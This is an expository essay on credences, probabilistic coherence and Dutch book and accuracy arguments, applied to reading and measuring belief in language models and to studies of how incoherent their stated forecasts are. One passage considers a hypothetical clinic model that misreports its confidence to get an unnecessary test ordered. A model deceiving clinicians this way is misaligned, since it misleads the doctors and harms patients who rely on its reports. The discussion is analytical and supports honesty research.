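# Coherence, Credence and Belief in Neural Networks

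## Degrees of belief and the numbers a language model offers

A credence is a degree of belief, usually expressed as a number between 0, for certainty that something is false, and 1, for certainty that it is true. Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability, so someone with coherent credences who has credence 0.7 in rain tomorrow has credence 0.3 in no rain. Theorists of rational choice developed the idea in the 1920s to describe people, or idealised versions of them. Researchers now also attribute credences to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, but whether the models literally have credences, and which numbers to assign them, are still open questions.

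Suppose a model helps a clinic decide whom to test for chronic kidney disease. After processing a patient's record, it writes 60% when a doctor asks for the probability that the patient has the disease. When the doctor asks for a yes or a no instead, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 as the next piece of text. It declines a bet that would gain it two points if the patient has the disease and lose it one point if not. A probe, a small classifier that estimates from the network's internal computations whether a statement is true, returns 0.7. Which of these numbers, if any, is the model's credence that the patient is ill? The case is invented, but Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use kidney screening as one of their settings for studying such systems, and they ask what to make of a model that puts an event at 60% and then turns down a bet on it at 2:1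 odds.

### Credence, full belief and utility

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, which is the thing that is true or false. Different sentences can express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss". The encyclopedia's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes the usual formal treatment, which identifies a proposition with the subset of possibilities in which it holds, out of all those that matter in the context. "This patient has kidney disease" and "it is false that this patient is free of kidney disease" pick out the same subset, so a rational person gives them the same credence. This standard is hard to meet when sentences are complicated, and because real people miss equivalences, some philosophers prefer to treat sentences as the objects of belief. The distinction between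 sentences and propositions is hard to ignore with language models, because people can only present them with sentences.

Belief also has a yes-or-no form, called full belief. According to the Lockean thesis, which takes its name from remarks by John Locke, there is a threshold somewhere between 1/2 and 1 such that a rational person fully believes a proposition exactly when their credence in it reaches the threshold. Lotteries pose a problem for this thesis. In a fair lottery with ten thousand tickets and one winner, the credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.9999, so with a threshold of 0.99 one should fully believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one of them will win. These beliefs cannot all be true, and the same problem arises for any higher threshold below 1 if the lottery is large enough. A threshold of exactly 1 avoids the problem, but it implies that anyone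 who fully believes that Millard Fillmore was the 13th US president ought to risk a million dollars on it to win one dollar.

What people do depends on their credences and also on utility, a number for how much someone values an outcome. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a mushroom that is either a delicious paddy straw or a lethal death cap. The finder has credence 0.8 that it is the paddy straw. A good meal has utility +1, death −100 and going hungry −1. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over the possible states of the world S, of the credence in each state times the utility of the outcome O that the act has in that state:

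EU(A) = Cr(S₁)·U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ)·U(Oₙ)

The expected utility of eating the mushroom is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, and that of leaving it is −1. A finder who maximises expected utility therefore leaves it, even though it is probably a paddy straw. With these utilities, eating is better only if the finder's credence that it is a paddy straw exceeds 99/101, or about 0.98. Someone who sees the finder leave the mushroom therefore learns very little about that credence, and learns nothing about it without knowing the utilities.

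Some early writers defined credence by betting. Under the definition Jackson reports in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, someone's credence in a proposition is *n* if they would buy or sell, for *n* units of utility, a bet that yields 1 unit if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. Serious objections have since made the definition less widely accepted. In the best known, the philosophers Eriksson and Hájek describe a Zen monk who is confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest but is indifferent among all outcomes, and so has no inclination to bet. The monk still seems to have credences. Betting may still be an imperfect way to measure them.

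### How a language model produces text

A language model operates on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Its input, called the context, is the user's prompt plus whatever the model has already written. From the context, the model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then draws one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Keeling and Street (2024) illustrate this process in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* with the question of who directed the film *Fight Club*. The program may first draw "David" and then, with "David" added to the context, "Fincher".

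A language model passes its input through many layers to produce an output. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how each token starts as a list of numbers, which every layer revises, partly with information from earlier tokens. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. Researchers can record them, change them and observe the effect on the output, a kind of access nobody has to a human brain.

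In pre-training, the model predicts how existing passages continue, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters further, often towards answers that human raters like. Neither phase of training necessarily rewards accurate reports of anything inside the network. After training, the parameters can stay the same while the context changes between conversations, so Smolin and Wilder distinguish a model from an instance, which is the model together with a particular text in its context. If there is a credence about the clinic's patient, it presumably belongs to the instance with the patient's record in its context.

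### What the four readings measure

The 60% is text that the model produced by sampling tokens, so another run on the same record might have produced 55% or 70%. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report cannot directly indicate a credence, though they allow that the spread of many reports might do so indirectly. Fine-tuning may also lead a model to write systematically distorted probabilities, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, and these would then fail to reflect whatever governs the model's decisions. Still, a stated probability is at least about the right subject, since "there is a 60% chance that this patient has kidney disease" is a claim about the patient.

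The 0.8 is an estimate of how likely the token "yes" is to follow this particular context, which can be completely unrelated to how likely the patient is to have kidney disease. If the prompt tells a story about a quack who diagnoses every visitor with kidney disease, "yes" is a very probable continuation whatever the patient's record contains.

Even for a straightforward question, deriving a credence in a proposition from token probabilities requires a rule, and Keeling and Street find fault with each rule they try. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.80 to "yes", 0.05 to "definitely", 0.05 to "no", 0.08 to "possibly" and 0.02 to tokens that don't answer the question. If only "yes" counts, the credence is 0.80. But "definitely" affirms the same proposition, and adding it gives 0.85. Affirmations and denials together total only 0.90, so one might divide 0.85 by 0.90 to get 0.94.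 This last rule ignores "possibly", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition, and there is no obvious way to combine the 0.08 probability of writing "possibly" with the degree of confidence the word conveys. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning can change all of these figures.

Token probabilities also depend on temperature, a setting the operator uses to sharpen or flatten the distribution. If "yes" and "no" were the only tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, halving the temperature would square the odds from 4:1 to 16:1 and put "yes" at 0.94. Doubling it would put "yes" at 0.67. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the non-arbitrary choice. That seems reasonable, but it fixes only the scale of the number, which is still the probability of a token. Asking the same question many times and counting the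 answers doesn't solve this problem, because the frequencies of one-token answers converge on the token probabilities.

Researchers still use token probabilities to measure belief. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), a study of medical diagnosis, scores each candidate diagnosis by the log-probabilities of the tokens in its label, normalises the scores across the candidates, and calls the correct diagnosis's share "gold belief". This share measures reasonably well which label the model favours at a given point in the text, but it also depends on which diagnoses are on the list.

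The probe's 0.7 is the output of a classifier separate from the model. Researchers usually run many sentences of known truth value through the model, record the activations, and train the probe to tell the true sentences from the false. The probe then uses the activations for a new sentence to estimate whether it belongs with the true ones or the false ones. Its output measures information in the activations, which the model may or may not use. Yamin and colleagues add that the labels bring in knowledge from outside the model, which makes it harder to interpret the output as the model's own belief. Keeling and Street also raise the possibility that a probe could predict truth from a model's desires, if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth.

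The refused bet gives only an upper bound on credence. At credence *p* the bet is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above 1/3. An agent that cares only about expected points and still refuses must therefore have a credence of at most 1/3, far below the other readings. Bets at other odds would narrow the range. But the inference depends on utilities, as it did with the mushroom, and Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain unusual behaviour in betting contexts. Herrmann and Levinstein make the more basic objection that a model cannot collect its winnings and might not care about them if it could. Both problems arise in experiments that compare stated probabilities with choices.

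If we apply the Lockean thesis with a threshold of 0.65, what the model fully believes depends on which reading we choose. The token probability and the probe each imply that it fully believes the patient is ill. Its stated probability implies no full belief either way. The refused bet, taken at face value, implies that it fully believes the patient is well, since a coherent credence of at most 1/3 in the disease leaves at least 2/3 for its absence.

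### Three questions about credence

The clinic's case mixes three questions: what credence one ought to have about this patient, what credence the model has, and whether the model has credences at all. A kidney specialist can answer the first from the patient's record, without examining the model. Answering the second requires evidence about the model and some reason to trust that a given reading reflects its credence. The answer to the third depends partly on what a credence is.

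In 2024, Keeling and Street judged it at least plausible that language models have credences, though they called the evidence inconclusive. They argued separately that the usual techniques for measuring credences might give false results even if the credences exist. Some sceptics rule out credences from the start, arguing that a language model merely predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and humans came to track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Their reply shows only that next-token training does not rule out belief.

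These distinctions matter when someone calls a model honest or deceptive. Suppose the patient's record supports a probability of only 5%. The model's 60% is then a bad estimate, which is all a clinic needs to know if it cares only about accuracy. If the model's credence was 0.6, it reported sincerely but was mistaken. If its credence was 0.05, it misreported, and if it did so to get an unnecessary test ordered, it deceived the doctor. If it has no credences, it was neither sincere nor deceptive, and the 60% is an error like a wrong reading on a broken thermometer. Yamin and colleagues make the same distinction between a decision maker who holds an inaccurate belief in good faith and a model whose stated probabilities do not reflect what drives its decisions. Developers would have to fix these two problems differently.

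Smolin and Wilder stress that deception means *knowingly* misleading someone, and they say that MASK, a benchmark for lying, rests explicitly on the premise that models have beliefs one can elicit. Accurate numbers from a model would not establish that premise. Keeling and Street quote some researchers who warn that a model could produce well-calibrated probabilities, which match the observed frequencies, simply by imitating a well-calibrated person.

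Jackson recounts that early writers took credences to be coherent by definition, and that it was often unclear whether they meant to describe actual people or ideally rational agents. Many epistemologists now accept that people have incoherent credences and regard coherence as a requirement of rationality. The classic argument for this requirement is that incoherent credences expose their holder to a Dutch book, a set of bets at the holder's own odds that loses money however things turn out. The argument assumes that the holder has credences and can't show what they are, because different sets of credences can be coherent. Credences of 0.6 that the patient has the disease and 0.4 that the patient doesn't are coherent, and so are credences of 0.8 and 0.2.

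## The Dutch book theorem and the argument built on it

Coherent credences obey three axioms. The axioms apply to a finite set of propositions that includes the negation of each of its members and the disjunction ("A or B") of any two. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, takes them from the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov's work of 1933:

- Non-negativity: no proposition has a credence below 0.
- Normalisation: every logical truth has credence 1.
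- Additivity: if A and B cannot both be true, then Cr(A or B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B).

"It will rain or it won't" is a logical truth, so normalisation and additivity together require the credences in rain and in no rain to sum to 1. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that the range from 0 to 1 is only a convention, since a scale from 0 to 100 would work as well. Normalisation and additivity look more substantive, because it is easy to imagine someone who breaks them. The Dutch book argument aims to show that such a person is irrational by considering how they would bet.

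### Two Dutch books

The buyer of a bet on a proposition pays a price and receives a stake if the proposition is true, or nothing if it is false. For someone who has credence 0.6 in rain and cares only about the average return in money, a bet on rain with a stake of $1 is worth 60 cents. At that price, they are equally willing to buy or sell the bet.

Suppose Nora has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it won't. A bookmaker sells her a $1 bet on rain and a $1 bet on no rain for 60 cents each, or $1.20 in total. Exactly one of the bets wins and pays her $1, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. The bookmaker didn't need to know anything about the weather to arrange this. If both her credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the two bets from her for 80 cents and collect $1.

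Breaking additivity has the same result. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent has credence 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.5 in "A or B", where A and B are incompatible. Let A be a win for the home team and B a draw. The agent buys a $1 bet on a win for 40 cents and a $1 bet on a draw for 20 cents, and sells a $1 bet on "win or draw" for 50 cents.

| Result | Bet on a win pays | Bet on a draw pays | Agent pays out on "win or draw" | Net prices | Total |
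|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | +$1.00 | 0 | −$1.00 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Draw | 0 | +$1.00 | −$1.00 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

The bets on a win and on a draw together pay the same as the bet on "win or draw", so the agent has paid 60 cents for a payoff they sold for 50 cents. If their credence in "win or draw" were above 0.6, they would lose by taking the opposite side of each bet.

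A single bet guarantees a loss for someone who violates either of the other two axioms. Someone with credence 0.9 in a logical truth will sell a bet on it for 90 cents and is certain to owe the buyer $1. Someone with a negative credence in a claim will pay another person to accept a bet on it, and will also have to pay out if the claim is true.

### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published the first proof that this holds in general. An assignment of credences to finitely many propositions is open to a Dutch book if and only if it is incoherent. An assignment that leaves out some negations or disjunctions counts as coherent if it can be extended to all of them without breaking an axiom. The Dutch book theorem proper is that incoherent credences are open to a sure loss. Hájek credits the converse theorem, that coherent credences are not, to Kemeny and Lehman,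 who proved it independently in 1955.

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) proves both directions geometrically. It treats a set of credences as a point with one coordinate for each proposition, so Nora's credences are the point (0.6, 0.6). Each possible state of the world is also a point, with a 1 for every true proposition and a 0 for every false one. Rain is (1, 0) and no rain is (0, 1). The coherent assignments are exactly the mixtures of these points, which are their weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The weights are the probabilities of the possible states, and the credence in a proposition is the total weight of the states in which it is true. In Nora's case the mixtures form the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). In the football example the states are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), and the mixtures fill a triangle.

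Nora's point, *c*, lies off the segment, and the nearest coherent point, *c\**, is (0.5, 0.5). We can construct a losing set of bets for her by setting the stake on each proposition to her credence in it minus the coherent one, which gives 10 cents on rain and 10 cents on no rain. She pays 6 cents for each bet and gets 10 cents back from the one that wins, so she loses 2 cents whether or not it rains.

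The recipe works for any incoherent assignment because a set of mixtures has no dents. From *c\**, the direction of any possible state *w* makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the direction of *c*. If the angle were smaller, a small step from *c\** towards *w* would reach a mixture closer to *c*, and *c\** would not be the nearest. Write S for the stakes *c* − *c\**, and let the dot stand for multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. What the bets pay minus what they cost is then

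S·(w − c) = S·(w − c\*) − S·(c − c\*) ≤ −|c − c\*|²

The agent loses at least the squared distance from their credences to the nearest coherent ones in every possible state. For Nora this is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which gives the loss of 2 cents.

Conversely, if someone's credences are a weighted average of the possible states, their price for any package of bets is the average of its payoffs in those states, with the same weights. An average can't be higher than every number that goes into it, so in at least one possible state the package pays back its price or more.

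*Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) identifies de Finetti's result with the fundamental theorem of asset pricing. Under that theorem, prices allow no riskless profit exactly when a suitable set of weights on the possible outcomes reproduces them. Economists don't usually read those weights as anybody's credences, because they also reflect how much traders value money in good times and bad.

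### How much a bettor can be sure of winning

Nora's credences are further from coherence than 0.51 and 0.51 would be. To measure the difference, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculate the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee, and they apply the measure to the probabilities that language models state. Take propositions E₁ to Eₙ with credences p₁ to pₙ. The propositions divide the possibilities into atoms, the finest outcomes they can tell apart. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if Eᵢ is true in atom j and 0 if it is false. A bettor puts a stake bᵢ on each Eᵢ, with a negative number for a bet against it. In atom j the bettor's profit is

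b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ)

The bettor wants stakes that maximise the smallest of these profits across all the atoms. Without a limit on stakes there is no largest profit, because, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) notes, multiplying every stake by the same number multiplies the profit too. Andrews and Sarkar therefore require the sizes of the stakes to add up to at most 1. Finding the best stakes is then a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that this maximum is zero if and only if the credences are coherent, and that it can be calculated without knowing which propositions are true.

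The largest guaranteed profit per unit staked equals the distance to the nearest coherent assignment, where distance is the largest gap on any single proposition. Against Nora, the bettor stakes 50 cents on each side and is certain to make 10 cents. The nearest coherent credences, 0.5 and 0.5, each differ from hers by 0.1. In the football example, the bettor divides the stake equally among three bets and makes 0.1/3, or about 0.033. Moving the three credences by 0.033 each, to 0.367, 0.167 and 0.533, makes them coherent, and no smaller adjustment would.

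We can see why the two numbers match by taking any coherent assignment q. It is a mixture of the atoms, so the average profit under q is at least the profit guaranteed in every atom. That average is b₁(q₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(qₙ − pₙ). Since the stakes add up to at most 1, it can't exceed the largest gap between q and p. This holds for every coherent q, so the guaranteed profit is no bigger than the largest gap between p and the nearest coherent assignment.

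It remains to show that the bettor can win that much. The proof uses a game in which an opponent chooses q to keep the bettor's average profit low. If the opponent has to choose first, the bettor puts the whole stake on the proposition with the largest gap and wins exactly that gap, so the opponent's best choice is the nearest coherent assignment. In a Dutch book the bettor has to choose first, but the minimax theorem, a standard result about games of this form, implies that the bettor can guarantee the same average profit in either order.

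The match depends on how the stakes are limited. According to *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), De Bona and Finger proved in 2015 that if each stake has its own limit, the largest sure loss equals the sum of the gaps, weighted by those limits. With a limit of $1 on each proposition, Nora loses the original 20 cents, which equals the sum of her two gaps of 0.1, each multiplied by $1.

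### From the theorem to a requirement of rationality

De Finetti's theorem is about numbers that someone uses as prices. It doesn't mention rationality, and it would hold for prices drawn at random. To conclude that rational credences must be coherent, one needs further premises, roughly these:

1. A person's credences are their betting prices, or at least justify them.
2. Bets that are fair one at a time are also fair in combination.
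3. Being open to a sure loss shows a defect in a person's beliefs.

The argument also needs the converse theorem, because exposure to sure losses counts against incoherence only if coherent people can avoid them. Hájek points out that everyone who breaks a given rule will eventually die, but this is no reason to follow the rule, because those who follow it will die too.

### Credences and betting prices

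People's betting prices depend on what money is worth to them. Hájek mentions someone who needs $1 to catch a bus home and will gamble at otherwise unreasonable odds to get it. More often, people refuse bets at good odds. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli suggested that the utility of wealth grows as its logarithm, so each doubling adds the same utility. In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a person who owns one pound and has credence 1/2 in rain can pay 40 pence for a bet that returns a pound if it rains. The bet gains 10 pence on average, but with logarithmic utility, accepting it has an expected utility of ½ log 1.6 + ½ log 0.6, or about −0.02, while declining has a utility of log 1 = 0. The person therefore declines, and anyone who inferred their credence from the refusal would underestimate it.

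Measuring the stakes in units of utility would avoid the problem, but Hájek objects that it may make the Dutch book argument redundant, because the usual definition of utility relies on a representation theorem that is already an argument for coherence. The theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility with some probability function.

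A more fundamental difficulty arises even for someone who values every penny equally. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, argue that offering a bet can change the credence it is supposed to reveal. The effect is sometimes causal. You may be confident that you will fall asleep tonight, but less confident if you had money on it, because trying to fall asleep might keep you awake. The offer can also be evidence, since a stranger who wants to bet against you may know something you don't. A bookmaker who will tell you which side you are on only after you agree to the bet is suspicious too, even though the offer doesn't favour either answer.

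On this account, a rational bettor relies on their credence that the proposition would be true if they made the bet, given that they have the opportunity to make it. This equals their ordinary credence only if the bet has no effect on whether the proposition is true and the offer carries no information about it. If an offer to sell them a bet lowers their credence and an offer to buy one raises it, there may be no single fair price at which they would both buy and sell. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who introduced the Dutch book idea in 1926, noticed this problem and compared it to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge that disturbs the field.

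*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accepts that credences aren't betting prices but still tries to defend the argument. It describes an imaginary double of the incoherent person, who has the same credences but wants only money and always maximises its expected amount. The double bets at prices equal to their credences, at least on propositions that their betting has no bearing on, and so will buy a Dutch book. Choosing a sure loss is irrational for someone who wants only money. The double's desires are odd but not irrational, and their choices follow correctly from their beliefs and desires, so the fault must lie in the beliefs, which the original person shares. This reasoning assumes that the rationality of a belief doesn't depend on what the believer wants. It also assumes that the same rules of coherence hold for every subject matter, so that a result about propositions unaffected by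 betting extends to the rest.

This seems a reasonable answer to interference, although Rabinowicz and Eriksson hold that evidential interference can in principle affect any proposition. We can test a requirement on credences in an imaginary case where offers carry no information. Interference is a bigger problem for a definition of credence as a disposition to bet, because we must already know the credence to describe the right imaginary case.

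### Bets in combination

Nora loses money only if she buys both bets. The premise that she should buy both if she finds each one fair is known as the package principle: the value of a collection of bets is the sum of their separate values. For ordinary people this is often false. Hájek imagines two bets whose prizes are each too small for a bus ticket but would together pay for one, so the pair is worth much more than the two bets valued separately. Placing one bet can also change the chances of winning another. A man may be confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but if she hates him betting on politics, a bet on Labour makes a bet on her mood less attractive.

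The double who values only money removes the bus-ticket problem, and restricting the argument to unaffected propositions removes the domestic one. But Nora can still see that the two weather bets together pay exactly $1, so it is unclear why she should value the pair at $1.20 just because she values each at 60 cents. For a coherent person the values do add up, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But that is a result of probability theory, and it doesn't show that someone who rejects additivity must add prices this way. Nora might say that she will buy either bet at 60 cents but not both. Of the three premises, the package principle seems the hardest to defend without assuming something close to the conclusion.

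Infinite packages raise a more serious problem. Hájek reports a case by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and Eve will be expelled from the Garden only if she takes infinitely many of them. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, but if she takes them all, she is expelled. The case threatens Dutch book arguments for an infinite version of additivity, but not those for the finite axioms.

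### What a sure loss reveals

Few people meet a bookmaker who wants to exploit their incoherence, and those who do can refuse to bet. Even if the danger were real, it would only be a practical reason to avoid incoherence. Hájek cites the philosopher David Christensen, who argues that if the authorities tortured everyone who violated probability theory, violating it would be unwise, but the torture wouldn't show that anything was wrong with the beliefs. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that the world might equally contain somebody who richly rewards incoherence.

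Incoherence can also be profitable without a special benefactor, as Hájek argued in a 2005 paper. Someone who regards 60 cents as a fair price for each of the weather bets is as willing to sell them as to buy them. If Nora sells both, she takes in $1.20 and pays out $1, so she is certain to gain 20 cents. Reversing every bet in a Dutch book turns it into a sure gain, and a coherent person can't make a sure gain from bets they regard as exactly fair. These sure gains seem to count in favour of incoherence if sure losses count against it.

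The symmetry disappears once people may also accept bets they regard as better than fair. A person with credence 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain will sell each bet for 60 cents and make the same 20 cents as Nora. A coherent person puts a positive value on any package that is certain to gain money, so coherence doesn't stop them from taking it. They still can't be Dutch-booked, because a package of bets that are each fair or better has an average return of at least zero by their own credences. Nora will also take the sure gain, but she is equally willing to take the sure loss.

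Defenders of the argument usually answer the practical objections by saying that the lost money is only a symptom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the bookmaker only in passing, and scholars disagree about what he meant to show. The passage that Hájek quotes emphasizes that an incoherent person's choices would depend on the form in which someone offered the options, "which would be absurd". This happens in the football example, where separate bets on a win and a draw together pay exactly what one bet on "win or draw" pays, yet the agent values the pair at 60 cents and the single bet at 50 cents. Brad Armendt, a later defender, calls this "divided-mind inconsistency".

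This reply no longer depends on bookmakers, but it still depends on the package principle. Someone who rejects that principle denies that they valued the two separate bets, taken together, at 60 cents, and so denies that they gave the same thing two values. Christensen objects instead that if a person is more confident in P than in "P or Q", the mistake seems to be in what they believe, and it is strange to trace it to their preferences among bets. In his own version, credences *sanction* certain odds as fair, whether or not the person wants to bet. If the credences of a simple agent who values only money sanction a set of bets with a guaranteed loss, Christensen considers those credences defective, both in that agent and in anyone else who has them.

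Critics doubt that this keeps preferences out. According to Hájek, Susan Vineberg finds "sanctioning as fair" vague and argues that the ways of making it precise bring preferences back in. In a 1997 abstract listed among PhilArchive's *Results for 'Dutch Book argument'*, Patrick Maher recommends replacing Dutch book arguments with a representation theorem.

### Accuracy dominance

James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, offered an argument in 1998 that doesn't mention bets. Its premise is that credences should be close to the truth, where the truth value of a proposition is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. One common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between credences and truth values. (Unlike calibration, it looks at each case separately.)

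If it rains, Nora's inaccuracy is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it doesn't rain, the terms swap and the total is the same. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have an inaccuracy of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case, so they are certain to be closer to the truth. Nora can work this out without looking at a forecast. In Joyce's terms, her credences are accuracy-dominated, and holding them is irrational for anyone who wants to be accurate.

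The geometry is the same as in the Dutch book proof. The Brier score is the squared distance from a point to the actual state of the world. Since the angle at the nearest coherent point is at least 90 degrees, moving there from an incoherent point reduces the squared distance to every possible state by at least the squared length of the move. Nora's improvement of 0.02 matches her earlier loss of 2 cents.

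The argument depends on how we measure inaccuracy. If we add up the differences without squaring them, Nora scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 in either case, and so do credences of 0.5 and 0.5. No coherent alternative is sure to score lower than she does. With three possibilities of which exactly one is true, this measure can even rank incoherent credences as more accurate than coherent ones. Coherent credences of 1/3 in each score 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 whichever is true, while the absurd choice of 0 in all three always gets the better score of 1.

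Joyce therefore needs a reason to reject the plain measure, and his 1998 conditions on measures of inaccuracy exclude it. Later versions of the argument usually require the measure to be strictly proper, which means that anyone with coherent credences expects their own to be less inaccurate than any others. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the plain measure is not, since a person with credence 0.6 in rain would expect a credence of 1 to be less inaccurate. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) draws on a theorem by Predd and colleagues, which shows that under continuous and strictly proper measures of this additive kind, each incoherent assignment has a coherent one that dominates it, and nothing dominates a coherent assignment.

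Strict propriety is plausible if we want a measure that doesn't push people away from well-founded opinions. A sceptic can still ask why every coherent assignment deserves this protection and incoherent ones don't, since treating them differently comes close to assuming that coherence is special.

Suppose Nora knows that the objective chance of rain is 0.6. Her credence in rain is then exactly right, and her mistake is her credence of 0.6 in no rain. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the only coherent credences in rain that are sure to score better than hers lie between about 0.49 and 0.51. That range excludes the credences she ought to have, 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, which score 0.32 if it rains but 0.72 if it doesn't, while hers score 0.52 either way.

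## How coherent the stated probabilities of language models are

Language models often state probabilities that would guarantee a bettor a profit if used as betting prices. Andrews describes how Betz and Richardson made language models more coherent in 2023 by training them further on their own output, and how Zhu and Griffiths found systematic incoherence in several families of models in 2024. Later researchers have measured how large the violations of coherence are and when they shrink.

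### Betting against stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on stock returns and scored them by the guaranteed profit per unit staked. They drew 100 stock-days, each pairing a stock with a date in late 2025. For each stock-day, a model received the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not the stock's name. It then gave the probability that the next day's return, on the same scale, would fall in one or more of four ranges with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain events. Each question went to a separate session, as if from a different user, so the model couldn't see the other questions or answers. They collected 365,100 answers, including those from variations on this design.

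In one particularly incoherent case, the stated probabilities were 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for a return between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. A bettor can buy a third of a unit on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611 and sell a third of a unit on the wide range for 0.2722. The payoffs cancel whatever the stock does, so the bettor keeps 0.0111.

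Betting against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, yielded the lowest average profit, 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit exceeded 0.01 on only a few stock-days. Rounding to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 yielded the highest average, 0.1994, so a bettor against that model was guaranteed an average profit of about a fifth of the total stake.

Accuracy varied much less than coherence. The Brier score, averaged here over events, ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. The small spread in accuracy is partly to be expected, because daily returns are so hard to predict. Someone who ignored the 60 returns and always gave the four ranges the bell-curve probabilities of 0.16, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.16 would be perfectly coherent and could expect a score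 of about 0.205. Incoherence also adds little to the score. By the geometry of accuracy dominance, answers at a distance of 0.2 from coherence have an avoidable squared error of at least 0.04, but that is only about 0.003 per event when spread over 14 events.

Questions that link several outcomes exposed more incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B the returns of two stocks and added 16 events involving both, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024. Adding events can never lower this profit, so they also compared sets with the same number of events. Sets whose answers had to satisfy one extra equation still yielded more profit, by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

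Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, in some cases raising the profit about tenfold. When Andrews and Sarkar added a note in which the person requesting the forecast mentioned having had coffee, or having a phone battery at 70%, GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent. The profit rose most with a note expressing optimism and one giving a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Of the relevant information they added, a count of past returns in each range improved coherence, while the company's name and a news headline worsened it. Asking about all 14 events in a single query almost eliminated the incoherence.

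### Tests on other questions

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built sets of logically related questions from prediction markets and news articles, and asked a model each question separately. They applied ten checks, including whether the model's probabilities for an event and its negation sum to 1. A set failed a check if the model's answers were at least as incoherent as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the sets built from prediction markets and 52% of those built from news articles.

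How well coherence predicted accuracy depended on the check. One check tests whether the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, equals the probability of P and Q. On the market questions, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores across models. For the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where more coherent models were, if anything, less accurate. A forecaster can pass the negation check with no knowledge of the questions by answering 50% to all of them.

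Paleka and colleagues also wrote a program that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its answers to make them more coherent. The adjusted forecasts were more coherent on the checks the program targeted but not reliably more accurate. This is consistent with the accuracy-dominance theorem, which guarantees an improvement for the set of answers as a whole. The program kept only the adjusted answer to the original question, which can become less accurate even when the set improves.

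In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared two ways of reading a probability from the same model. Each of their 160 items has three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For example, one text may entail another, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of answers. They tested Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available language model, and Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text.

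| Reading | Average distance of a pair's sum from 1 | Average sum |
|---|---|---|
| Jev's own probabilities | 0.064 | 1.05 |
| Qwen's stated probabilities | 0.122 | 1.05 |
| Qwen's token probabilities | 0.293 | 0.74 |

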